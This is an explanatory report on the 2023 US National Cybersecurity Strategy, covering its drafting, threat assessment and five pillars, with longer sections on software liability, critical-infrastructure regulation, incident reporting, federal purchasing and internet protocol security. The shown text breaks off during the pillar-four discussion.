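# The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy

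## What was the strategy, and what did its five pillars say?

The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) was a 39-page statement of how the US government meant to protect the country's computers and networks. President Joe Biden's administration released it on March 2, 2023, replacing a 2018 strategy from the first Trump administration. It remained in place until March 6, 2026, when the second Trump administration issued its own.

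The strategy created no legal duties by itself. Companies could ignore it without breaking the law, and an agency that wanted to regulate still needed an existing power or a new act of Congress. Cimpanu (2023), in *White House unveils National Cybersecurity Strategy*, described it as a list of goals rather than rules, and noted that the White House would need new laws from Congress to help reach those goals. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), likewise read it as a statement of "strategic intent". A separate implementation plan set out the assignments and deadlines four months later.

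### Who wrote it

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), then a very new White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity, led the drafting. The idea for the office came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel authorised by Congress and chaired by Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. King, Gallagher and Inglis told senators that the commission's report of March 11, 2020 made 82 recommendations. One of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, was to create a Senate-confirmed national cyber director. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar view that September, after finding it unclear which official was responsible for carrying out the 2018 strategy. Congress then created ONCD in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021,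 according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023).

The first national cyber director was Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency who had sat on the Solarium Commission. Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, picked Inglis's office to lead work on the strategy, according to The Record's *Inglis*. By September 2022 the office had received feedback from more than 300 organisations, over two thirds of them private. CyberScoop's *Biden’s cyber strategy expected to boost federal role in protecting critical systems* described six working groups and a drafting team under Rob Knake, Inglis's deputy for strategy and budget. The final round of approvals involved more than 20 departments and agencies, The Washington Post reported in January 2023.

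The strategy came out later than planned. Axios' *The White House's newest cyber official makes his case* (2022) gave September 2022 as the release date. Inglis left two weeks before the strategy appeared, and his deputy, Kemba Walden, presented it as acting director. FedScoop's *White House cybersecurity strategy to force large companies to make systems secure* names Inglis as the primary author.

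ONCD shared responsibility for cyber policy with the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Anne Neuberger ran cyber policy there, and her aide Steve Kelly worked on the text with Knake. At the launch, Neuberger called the collaboration a great partnership. The Washington Times (2023), relying on a report in Slate, described a clash between her and Inglis over which agencies could write and enforce rules for which industries. Congress had created ONCD to settle who was in charge, but under the published strategy it would coordinate implementation "under the oversight of NSC staff", who would also lead whenever the work called for new policy. GAO found that the document only partly addressed the division of roles.

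The other main agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. CISA coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, which means systems such as power, water, pipelines and hospitals whose failure would endanger security, public safety or the economy. The government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Each has a lead agency that deals day to day with the companies and local bodies that own the equipment, and CISA works across all of them.

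### The incidents and the adversaries

Biden's officials inherited two large intrusions. Russia had compromised Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds, and China had compromised servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email system. FedScoop points out that attackers gained access to large numbers of client systems by breaching a single supplier, SolarWinds, and later did the same through the software company Kaseya.

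Then, in May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, software that locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. One of the country's largest fuel pipelines shut down temporarily, and drivers queued at petrol stations. Neuberger discussed the case at length at the launch event, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, transcribed in *The Biden-Harris Administration’s National Cybersecurity Strategy*. She explained that officials had long expected an attack on that scale, but from a hostile state in a crisis rather than a criminal gang with fairly routine tools. They also discovered that the government did not know what security practices pipeline operators had in place.

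By then, ransomware had also hit hospitals, schools and food companies. The reported value of ransomware-related incidents in 2021 was about $886 million, according to Treasury data cited by GAO. The White House put total economic losses in the billions of dollars a year but gave no source.

The strategy ranked China first among threats from foreign governments, calling it the "broadest, most active, and most persistent threat" to government and private networks. The administration saw China as the only country that both wanted to remake the international order and was gaining the means to do so. The Congressional Research Service noted that China had replaced Russia at the top of the list. Russia came next, for using cyber operations to coerce its neighbours and for sheltering criminals. The strategy cited NotPetya, Russia's 2017 attack on Ukraine, which spread across three continents and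 caused billions of dollars in damage. Iran and North Korea followed, North Korea partly because it stole cryptocurrency to fund its nuclear programme.

The administration classed criminal groups' operations as a threat to national security, which made it possible to use diplomats, spies and the military, as well as the police, against them.

### The two shifts and the five pillars

In response, the White House proposed "two fundamental shifts". The first was to "rebalance the responsibility to defend cyberspace" away from individuals, small businesses and local governments and onto the "most capable and best-positioned actors", chiefly large technology providers, system owners and government itself. The second was to "realign incentives to favor long-term investments", so that companies and agencies would choose durable security over quick fixes.

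The strategy pursued these shifts through five pillars, divided into 27 strategic objectives. The table draws on GAO's list of the objectives and on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023).

| Pillar | Objectives | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defend critical infrastructure | 5 | Minimum security requirements for critical sectors; closer work between government and operators; better-integrated federal cyber centres; a new incident response plan; modern federal networks |
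| 2. Disrupt and dismantle threat actors | 5 | Continuous campaigns against hackers; joint operations with companies; faster warnings to victims; less abuse of US cloud services; a broad effort against ransomware |
| 3. Shape market forces to drive security and resilience | 6 | Privacy legislation; security labels for connected devices; liability for insecure software; security conditions in grants and contracts; a study of federal cyber insurance |
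| 4. Invest in a resilient future | 6 | Repairs to the internet's basic protocols; research; encryption that quantum computers cannot break; secure clean energy; digital identity; a workforce strategy |
| 5. Forge international partnerships to pursue shared goals | 5 | Coalitions; training and equipment for partners; help for allies under attack; enforcement of norms; trusted supply chains |

The strategy pursued the first shift mainly through regulation in pillar one and software liability in pillar three, and the second mainly through pillar four. Pillar two dealt with attackers, and pillar five with the countries that might help against them.

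### Pillar two: making attacks not worth the trouble

Pillar two treated ransomware gangs as businesses, which a government can in principle make unprofitable by continually destroying their servers, seizing their money and arresting their staff. The White House wanted disruption campaigns "so sustained and targeted" that criminals would stop making money and foreign governments would stop seeing hacking as an effective tool. At CSIS, Walden said that cybercrime was easy to get into and paid well, and that she wanted to change both by arresting the criminals, tearing down their infrastructure and taking "money off the table".

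None of these methods was new in 2023. Federal agencies had already taken down botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and recovered ransom payments, and the FBI had recently broken up the Hive ransomware group. The strategy aimed to make such operations continuous instead of one at a time. It gave a larger role to the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, a multi-agency body that would coordinate more takedowns at a faster pace.

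The military's part rested on "defend forward", which *The Biden-Harris Administration Releases New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (Lostri and Pell, 2023) explains as cyber operations that US forces carry out outside the Defense Department's own networks. The White House credited the approach with exposing malware and stopping some attacks before they reached their targets. It also told the department to write a new cyber strategy, which the department did within the year. The full version is classified, but the Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) lists the national strategy among the documents whose priorities it implements.

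The published strategy does not explicitly authorise offensive hacking, though it lists military power, "both kinetic and cyber", among the instruments the country might use. Slate, which saw a draft in January 2023, had reported that it authorised defence, intelligence and law enforcement agencies to break into the networks of criminals and foreign governments, in retaliation or pre-emptively. A sentence that Slate quoted, about making malicious actors incapable of sustained campaigns, survived word for word into the final version. When a reporter asked about the issue on the eve of the release, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), an official would not discuss particular operations, but described a "more forward-leaning position" and included military tools among the president's options. Slate may well have been right about the intent,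 but the public document is weaker evidence for it than the word "authorises" suggests.

Much of the rest of the pillar concerned information sharing. The White House acknowledged that private security companies often see more of what attackers are doing than the government does. It proposed that companies organise through nonprofit hubs, which could host small, temporary cells of trusted specialists. Each cell would work on one threat, exchange information with federal agencies, and help take down the attacker's systems. The model was the 2021 operation against the Emotet botnet, in which agencies, foreign partners and companies worked together.

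The government also promised to warn organisations faster when it learned that hackers were targeting them or might already be inside their systems. CISA and the FBI already did some of this. The lead agency for each sector would work out what intelligence its companies needed and set up ways to share warnings and technical indicators, and for companies to report back. Because engineers without a security clearance can't read classified warnings, the administration promised to review its declassification rules and consider clearances for more infrastructure operators. It also aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, partly through a know-your-customer rule for cloud providers.

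Ransomware had an objective to itself, with four lines of effort.

1. International cooperation to disrupt ransomware groups and isolate the countries that shelter them. The main vehicle was the Counter-Ransomware Initiative, which by Neuberger's count had 36 partner countries plus the European Union. In January 2023 it started a task force under Australian leadership to share information on attackers.
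2. Investigation, and the use of law enforcement and other powers against the gangs' infrastructure. CISA and the FBI jointly chaired a task force to keep federal agencies from getting in each other's way.
3. Stronger defences in critical infrastructure, so that an attack would do less damage.
4. Action against money laundering through cryptocurrency, including pressure on the illicit exchanges where gangs cash out and wider adoption of international anti-laundering standards.

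Russia was the weak point because police work across borders depends on the other country investigating and extraditing suspects. Officials on the press call described Russia as a "de facto safe haven" where this did not happen. The remaining option was to make it risky for suspects to leave Russia. The FBI and the Secret Service had caught some on holiday abroad, and one official thought that being unable to leave the country "might create a bit of a deterrent effect". That claim is modest compared with the strategy's aim of making cybercrime unprofitable.

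In the strategy, the administration "strongly discourages" ransom payments but does not propose banning them, which would be the most direct way to cut attackers' profits. It asks victims to report attacks whether or not they pay.

### Pillar five: allies, norms and suppliers

At CSIS, Neuberger distinguished between criminals, whose money and infrastructure the government could go after, and states, for which she saw international norms as the core tool. Pillar five set out most of the approach to states. Its stated aim was a world in which responsible behaviour by states is rewarded and irresponsible behaviour is "isolating and costly".

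Every member of the United Nations had already endorsed voluntary peacetime norms, including a promise not to damage critical infrastructure intentionally in breach of international law. The White House conceded that these norms do not enforce themselves. It wanted many governments to jointly name the state behind an attack, then impose penalties through sanctions, diplomatic isolation, law enforcement or "counter-cyber" operations. Joint attribution was established practice by 2023. Imposing penalties was harder, and the document gave no threshold for when they would follow or guidance on how heavy they should be.

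Joint action of this kind needs a coalition. The largest one the strategy named had formed around the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which the United States and 60 other countries launched in April 2022 to support an open internet. Smaller groups had more practical tasks. The United States was working with India, Japan and Australia (the Quad) to improve information sharing between national computer emergency response teams, and with Australia and Britain (AUKUS) to protect critical technologies. The administration also wanted regional centres modelled on the European Cybercrime Centre, which trains police and helps to identify attackers. The Justice, Defense and State Departments would help partners with weaker defences build up their police forces, military cooperation and incident response.

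The White House also made a more specific promise about helping allies during an attack. Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro had all recently suffered serious attacks, and Albania was the example given on the press call. After Iranian intelligence services disrupted Albania's government networks in 2022, the United States helped with the response and imposed sanctions on individuals it held responsible. But it had no standing procedure for giving such help. The White House promised to write policies on when assistance would be in the national interest, identify which agencies' people and equipment could be sent, and remove financial and procedural barriers. The United States was also leading work within NATO on a "virtual" support capability to let members help one another during an incident.

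Outside experts disagreed about how much emphasis international work deserved. Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity policy scholar at Tufts University, told CyberScoop during the drafting that international efforts had been "so unproductive thus far" that the government should concentrate on domestic work, at least in the short term. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *How will the US counter cyber threats?* argued that the strategy put off any rigorous treatment of allies and so gave "short shrift" to the global nature of the problem in every pillar. That criticism is partly justified, because much of pillar five lists partnerships that already existed, with less on what allies should do differently.

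The last objective covered supply chains. American networks depend on foreign parts and software, and a supplier influenced by a hostile government could build in a weakness or cut off deliveries. The White House wanted more critical components to come from the United States or close partners. Its model was fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, where the government was funding work on Open RAN, a design that lets operators combine equipment from different makers instead of buying a whole network from one company. It planned to extend this approach to other critical technologies, with a State Department fund for semiconductor and telecommunications supply chains. Two existing executive orders, one from Trump's first term, already let the government act against technology controlled by foreign adversaries, and the strategy relied on those orders rather than proposing new powers.

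## How was responsibility to move to those best able to bear it?

The case for moving responsibility to software vendors starts with the fact that they decide how carefully to write and test their products, while their customers suffer most of the loss if an attacker finds a flaw. A hospital might cancel operations, for example, or a small business might lose its records. A company that sold faulty brakes would expect lawsuits, but software vendors have mostly escaped them because the licence that a customer accepts on installation usually disclaims responsibility for damage. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind a hack usually causes.

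Most customers can't tell a secure product from an insecure one before they buy, so they can't easily punish careless vendors by buying elsewhere. A careful vendor therefore has higher costs and gains little from the extra spending. The White House concluded that markets "often reward" companies that sell vulnerable products.

The strategy's remedy follows an old idea in legal economics. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued for placing accident costs on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm at least expense. For a software flaw, that is usually the vendor, which can fix the code once, while customers would each have to notice the problem and work around it. The White House said that an employee's mistake of clicking on a suspicious link "should not have national security consequences".

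### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A vendor with 10,000 customers finds a flaw shortly before release. If the product ships with the flaw, attackers will exploit it and customers will lose $500 each, or $5 million in total. The table shows what a vendor that cares only about its own costs would do.

| Legal rule | If the fix costs $2 million | If the fix costs $8 million |
|---|---|---|
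| Liability disclaimed by contract | Ships the flaw | Ships the flaw |
| Liability for unreasonable conduct | Fixes it | Ships the flaw |
| Safe harbor whose practices require the fix | Fixes it | Probably ships the flaw and gives up the protection |
| Safe harbor whose practices miss the flaw | Ships the flaw | Ships the flaw |

Because the vendor has disclaimed liability, the flaw costs it nothing, so it has no financial reason to pay for a repair. It saves $2 million by leaving the flaw in place, while its customers lose $5 million.

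Liability for unreasonable conduct changes that. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A vendor that skips a $2 million repair and causes $5 million of harm fails the test and owes its customers the $5 million, so making the repair is cheaper. The $8 million repair costs more than the harm, so leaving the flaw in place is reasonable and the customers bear the loss. Even strict liability, under which a vendor pays however careful it was, would shift that loss to the vendor without getting the flaw fixed, since paying $5 million in damages is cheaper than spending $8 million.

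A safe harbor replaces the court's judgement with a set of practices known in advance. A vendor that can show it followed them owes nothing, even if a flaw gets through. If the practices would have caught the $2 million flaw, the vendor has to fix it to qualify. Otherwise, the vendor can leave the flaw in and keep its protection, and the customers bear the losses as before.

Real cases are more complicated. If the chance of an attack were below 40%, the expected harm would be under $2 million, and the vendor could skip even the cheaper repair without being negligent under Hand's test. Few people sue over $500, so unless customers can bring a class action or a regulator can act for them, the vendor will expect to pay only part of the $5 million. If it expects fewer than 4,000 of the 10,000 customers to collect, it saves money by shipping the product with the flaw.

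### Objective 3.3: liability for insecure software

The White House could not create this liability itself, so objective 3.3 described a law it wanted Congress to pass. The law would stop manufacturers and software publishers "with market power" from "fully" disclaiming liability by contract. Under this wording, a start-up could apparently keep its disclaimer, and a large vendor could perhaps still cap what it owed.

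Vendors would also have a duty of care towards consumers, businesses and critical infrastructure providers. The White House accepted that even the most advanced security programmes let some vulnerabilities through, so vendors would be liable only if they had failed to take reasonable precautions. The strategy's examples of bad practice were shipping a product with known vulnerabilities or insecure default settings, and building in third-party code of unknown origin. Software in "specific high-risk scenarios" would have to meet a higher standard, though the White House did not name them.

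The safe harbor would draw on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) Secure Software Development Framework. The framework covers preparing an organisation for secure development, protecting code from tampering, producing well-secured releases and responding to vulnerabilities. It mostly describes how a company should work, rather than what properties the finished code should have. The White House wanted the safe harbor to change as tools for secure development improved.

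Commercial products contain a lot of open-source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often write. Under objective 3.3, the developer of an open-source component would not be responsible when a company built it into a product for sale. The company would be responsible for the whole product.

The White House left open who could sue, for what kinds of loss, and who would check a company's claim to the safe harbor. In the worked example, whether the vendor spends the $2 million depends on those details.

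Vendor liability had been politically toxic for years. Lostri and Pell quote the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig, who called it "the third rail of cybersecurity policy", partly because secure code is hard to define in law. Large programs all contain bugs, and engineers can disagree about whether a bug was inexcusable. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, had advocated vendor liability since at least 2003, but in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) he warned that "the hard parts are always the implementation details", such as what a requirement means technically, who pays for it and who verifies the work.

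Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at the University of California, Berkeley, offered an answer in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). He would start with a floor, a list of well-known coding weaknesses and other inexcusable features that would make a vendor liable however it developed the software. Above the floor, courts would look for design defects, and a safe harbor would protect vendors from liability for flaws that are hard to detect. This seems a good answer because it defines some kinds of insecure code, which is much easier than defining secure code.

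The safe harbor is harder to defend. Because the NIST framework concerns process, a vendor with excellent records and poor code might qualify. In *Shields Up for Software* (2023), the legal scholars Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky proposed pairing the safe harbor with automatic liability for certain defined worst practices. That would catch crude failures, as Dempsey's floor would. It would do less about a vendor that ran all the recommended tests badly, so someone would still have to inspect the work as well as the documents.

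Critics could also object that small firms are the least able to pay for lawyers, audits and insurance. The White House replied that the new law should keep start-ups and other small companies able to compete, and the market-power condition serves that aim. But the duty of care had no such condition, so a small supplier whose large customers refuse to sign its disclaimer could still face claims.

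Lostri and Pell expected some industry opposition over the design of the safe harbor, and thought it far from certain that Congress would act. ONCD consulted legal experts, and in the *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024) the White House promised workshops, further proposals and a review of existing law by early 2025. Fourteen months after the strategy, the task was still to "explore approaches". Biden left office on January 20, 2025 without publishing a bill, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced one to create the general regime that objective 3.3 described. As of late 2026, the strategy's proposed limit on disclaimers is still not law.

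The European Union has legislated on both liability and security requirements. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they took care, and bars them from excluding that liability by contract. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The directive is stricter than objective 3.3, under which liability depended on carelessness, but it protects fewer people. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of non-professional data, so the customers in the worked example would recover nothing if their $500 were lost business. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements that makers of software and connected devices must meet before sale. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited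 vulnerabilities within 24 hours since September 11, 2026, and most of their other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Both laws exempt open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

### Objective 1.1: minimum requirements for critical infrastructure

Liability threatens to make companies pay for harm after it occurs. For services such as water and fuel, the White House also wanted rules that applied beforehand. It judged that voluntary measures had helped but had left "inadequate and inconsistent outcomes". The economic reasoning was similar. An operator that invests in security has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and a minimum standard stops companies from competing by cutting security spending.

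Agencies would first use the powers they already had. Where those fell short, the administration would ask Congress for more. It would also encourage states and independent regulators to use their own powers. Lostri and Pell gave food and agriculture, government facilities and critical manufacturing as examples of sectors that would need new legislation. The White House also planned to look for gaps in the government's powers over cloud providers, on which many other sectors depend.

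The White House wanted performance-based rules, which set a result and let each operator choose how to reach it. A regulator might require a pipeline company to keep its control systems running when its office network fails, without specifying the equipment. Regulators were to build on existing guidance, namely CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals and NIST's cybersecurity framework. The strategy also encouraged them to favour designs that fail safely and recover quickly.

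The White House never quite resolved whether infrastructure operators should be relieved of responsibility or given more of it. Its argument for the first shift lists them among those with "limited resources and competing priorities", alongside individuals and small businesses. The next paragraph makes the owners and operators of critical systems responsible for protecting them. A large electricity company can bear that responsibility, but a rural water utility with a handful of staff looks more like the overburdened users the strategy meant to relieve. The White House suggested that regulators let operators recover security costs through the rates they charge, or through the tax system, but it provided no money for this.

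Companies that answer to several regulators worried about duplication. ONCD and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and regulation, would lead an effort to harmonise the rules and, where feasible, the audits. A September 2023 federal review covered 52 incident-reporting requirements, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026). The White House then planned pilot schemes for reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's finding that a company complies.

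Progress since then looks poor. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted three major cybersecurity rules under way in the Department of Homeland Security alone: a Coast Guard rule for ports and shipping, a proposed rule for pipelines and railways, and CISA's incident-reporting rule. Each came from a different agency and had its own definitions, timelines and reporting requirements.

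### Water systems

The White House counted water among the sectors where it had already set requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the memorandum for water on March 3, 2023, the day after the strategy came out.

States already inspected public water systems periodically, in what are called sanitary surveys. According to Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, EPA now interpreted its existing regulations to require states to also evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps. States could do this in the surveys or through an equivalent process. According to Mondaq's *Challenges to EPA's Water Facility Cybersecurity Mandates Successful*, utilities would have had to fix the weaknesses inspectors found, and EPA relied on the Safe Drinking Water Act for its authority.

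The attorneys general of Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals on April 17, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Two industry groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined them. AWWA (2023) objected that EPA had departed from the process Congress had set up and that sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job". Iowa predicted significantly higher water prices in small and rural systems (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule*, 2023).

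The court suspended the memorandum on July 12, 2023, and EPA withdrew it in October. The judges never ruled on whether EPA had the authority it claimed, but the case shows the risk of stretching an older law to cover a new problem. That risk grew in June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that EPA asked states to keep reviewing cybersecurity voluntarily, and the 2024 implementation plan offered water utilities assessments, training and advice. A 2018 law still requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, but EPA has not replaced the mandate it withdrew. Attacks on the water sector's operational technology continued in the summer of 2026, according to Starks (2026) in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*. The second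 Trump administration prefers partnerships, and its own strategy rejects new mandates. In September, Geller (2026), in *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*, reported on a Texas partnership that the administration wants other places to copy.

### Pipelines and railways

Pipeline regulation has lasted better, largely because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had clearer authority. Congress had authorised the agency to issue security directives without the usual period of public comment. TSA began issuing them for pipelines in May 2021, after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and later did the same for railways. GAO counted five directives across pipelines, freight rail and passenger rail.

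TSA's early pipeline directives were prescriptive, but the agency moved to a performance-based approach in 2022. A later revision required operators to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year. Jason Christopher of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told SecurityWeek that the revised directive gave companies "important flexibility" to use standards they already followed. That flexibility is close to the approach set out in the strategy's objective 1.1.

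The weakness is that directives expire and TSA has to keep renewing them. In November 2024, TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* proposed a permanent rule that would require certain pipeline and rail companies to run cyber risk management programmes and report incidents. Some long-distance bus operators would only have to report incidents. The Congressional Research Service still listed the rule as a proposal in June 2026. Meanwhile, pipeline companies that TSA designates as critical must submit a cybersecurity plan for its approval, according to PRIA's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), which summarises a notice from that January.

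### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) should have been the easiest of these instruments to deliver, since Congress had already passed it and CISA only had to write the rule implementing it. Companies in critical sectors would then have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing one had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The aim was to warn other likely victims quickly and give the government a fuller picture of attacks, but CIRCIA does not require companies to improve their security.

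CISA's proposed rule, published in April 2024, drew heavy criticism. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, the main complaints were that the rule covered too many companies, demanded sensitive information from victims and did little to align with other reporting rules. Commenters also feared that its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with trivial reports and defeat the purpose of the law.

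CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. It planned another round of public meetings for spring 2026, but a lapse in the department's funding delayed them. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) gave September as the new target. CISA missed that target too. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on November 10.

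Sean Cairncross, the current national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* reports that participants in a recent GAO panel said a single incident at a utility can still require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The government had not released the final rule when the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* on October 6, so outsiders could not tell how much CISA had changed the rule. Until it takes effect, Mascellino notes, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

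## How was long-term investment to be encouraged, and where did AI fit in?

The second shift concerned what companies would buy and build next, whereas minimum requirements and reporting rules mostly concern equipment they already run. The White House wanted companies and agencies to "defend the systems we have now" while paying for new ones that are easier to defend, and admitted that balancing the two would be "no easy task".

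Part of the difficulty is that the savings come years after the spending. Suppose a city spends $1 million a year protecting an old control system. It could replace the system for $4 million and then spend only $200,000 a year on protection. The replacement would pay for itself in five years, but a manager with a one-year budget will probably keep patching the old system.

The Bush, Obama and first Trump administrations had also tried to encourage long-term investment, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, so this shift was less novel than the first. The Biden administration looked for places where "minimally invasive actions" would do the most good, and it often attached conditions to money the government was already spending. It also planned to remove or otherwise secure, within a decade, old systems on civilian agencies' own networks that could not support modern security.

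### Federal purchasing

The government buys a lot of commercial software, and vendors often sell the government the same product they sell to everyone else. In the example above, the vendor saved $2 million by shipping a flaw. If the vendor earned $3 million from federal contracts, and could keep those contracts only by following practices that would have caught the flaw, it would pay for the repair. Its other customers would then get a safer product too. This method has little effect on vendors that sell nothing to the government.

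The main requirement came from Executive Order 14028, which Biden signed in May 2021. Under a September 2022 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, agencies could use a vendor's software only if the vendor attested that it followed secure development practices drawn from the NIST framework. CISA released the standard attestation form in March 2024, according to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *2024 Report on the Cybersecurity Posture of the United States* (2024). The government also proposed purchasing rules that would bar agencies from buying vulnerable connected devices and require software bills of materials, which list a product's components. Those rules were not final when Biden left office.

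A company that signed a false attestation risked liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. The Justice Department's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative applies the act to security promises. In 2023 it settled with two vendors that had misrepresented their products' security.

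The cases have continued under Trump. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies machines with security vulnerabilities. It did not admit liability. The payment is a modest deterrent for a company with more than $4 billion in annual revenue.

The attestation scheme was weak because nobody routinely checked the forms. Biden tried to fix this with Executive Order 14144, signed on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. It called for contract terms requiring vendors to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence. CISA would check them, ONCD would publish the results, and the government could refer failures to the Attorney General.

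Trump removed those provisions in June 2025. His order kept NIST's work on updating the framework and advising industry, but vendors would not have to prove anything to CISA. In January 2026, OMB also withdrew the 2022 memo, though agencies can still ask for the form if they think the risk justifies it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*, a law firm's commentary, describes both changes as part of a wider move away from binding requirements.

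The False Claims Act still applies to vendors that make false promises about security, but ending the general requirement means fewer vendors have to make such promises, which narrows the act's reach. Defence contractors are the main exception. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in a certification scheme for companies that handle its sensitive information, though it covers their own networks rather than the products they sell.

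### Infrastructure grants

The Bipartisan Infrastructure Law, the Inflation Reduction Act and the CHIPS and Science Act gave the administration large sums to spend on roads, power grids, factories and broadband. A security condition on a grant requires the recipient to protect what it builds, and the grant can pay for some of that protection. This suits equipment that will stay in service for decades, because adding security later usually costs more.

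Conditions on funding can also exclude the applicants who most need help. The infrastructure law required some projects to have a cybersecurity plan covering their whole life, and a small utility may not have anyone who can write one. The White House therefore promised to balance requirements with technical assistance. In November 2023 the Department of Energy announced $70 million to help rural, municipal and small investor-owned electricity companies improve their security.

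ONCD and CISA published a playbook for grant-making agencies in December 2024, but its model language was optional. Agencies also need new funding to which they can attach cybersecurity conditions, and less is now available. Congress cancelled some unspent Inflation Reduction Act funds in July 2025, and the infrastructure law's five years of funding ended in September 2026.

### Labels for connected devices

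The strategy's examples of connected devices included baby monitors, fitness trackers and industrial sensors. Many had weak default settings, and some could not be updated. Attackers can hijack such devices in bulk and use them against someone else, so the owner may not notice. A security label would let shoppers compare products, so a manufacturer that spent more on security could expect to win some sales.

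The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a voluntary label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. To earn it, a device would have to meet criteria based on NIST's work, such as unique default passwords and secure software updates. The Department of Energy separately studied labels for smart meters and solar inverters.

The FCC chose UL Solutions, a product-testing company, to run the labelling programme, then began investigating its ties to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any labelled products were on sale. But Trump's June 2025 order kept a plan to require the label, from January 4, 2027, on consumer devices that federal agencies buy. That requirement would probably do more to get manufacturers to use the label than shoppers' interest in security would, because it would give them a definite customer.

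### Insurance against a catastrophe

An insurer can cover a fire at one factory because the other factories it insures are unlikely to burn on the same day, but a cyberattack on a widely used cloud service could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Insurers protect themselves with caps and exclusions, which leave companies uncovered for the worst events.

The White House promised to study a federal backstop, under which the government would pay part of the losses from a catastrophe. The closest model is the terrorism insurance programme Congress created in 2002, which pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible. The White House argued that designing help in advance would be better than "rushing to develop an aid package" afterwards.

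A federal backstop for cyber insurance could weaken the incentive to invest in security, because companies and insurers would expect taxpayers to absorb the largest losses. It could also strengthen that incentive if the government covered only insurance policies that required good security. The strategy left the conditions open. The Treasury finished its first assessment at the end of 2023 and concluded that the form of a federal response deserved further study. Congress does not appear to have created a backstop since.

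### Pillar four: building things that are easier to defend

Pillar four covered work that no single company has much reason to pay for. The clearest example is securing the internet's basic protocols. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach, and these announcements are largely accepted without verification. A false announcement, whether malicious or accidental, can misdirect traffic.

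One remedy is a route origin authorisation, a signed record of which network may announce a block of addresses. Other networks can check the record and reject announcements that conflict with it. This catches false claims about where a route starts, but not every manipulation along the way. It works only if many networks publish and check these records, so early adopters gain little.

The government itself was slow to adopt these records, partly because agencies needed an agreement with the registry that manages North American addresses, and officials had to draft a template acceptable to federal lawyers. ONCD published a roadmap for wider adoption in September 2024, about two months after its deadline in the White House implementation plan. The strategy listed two other weak points: unencrypted requests to the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, and slow adoption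 of IPv6, the newer addressing system.

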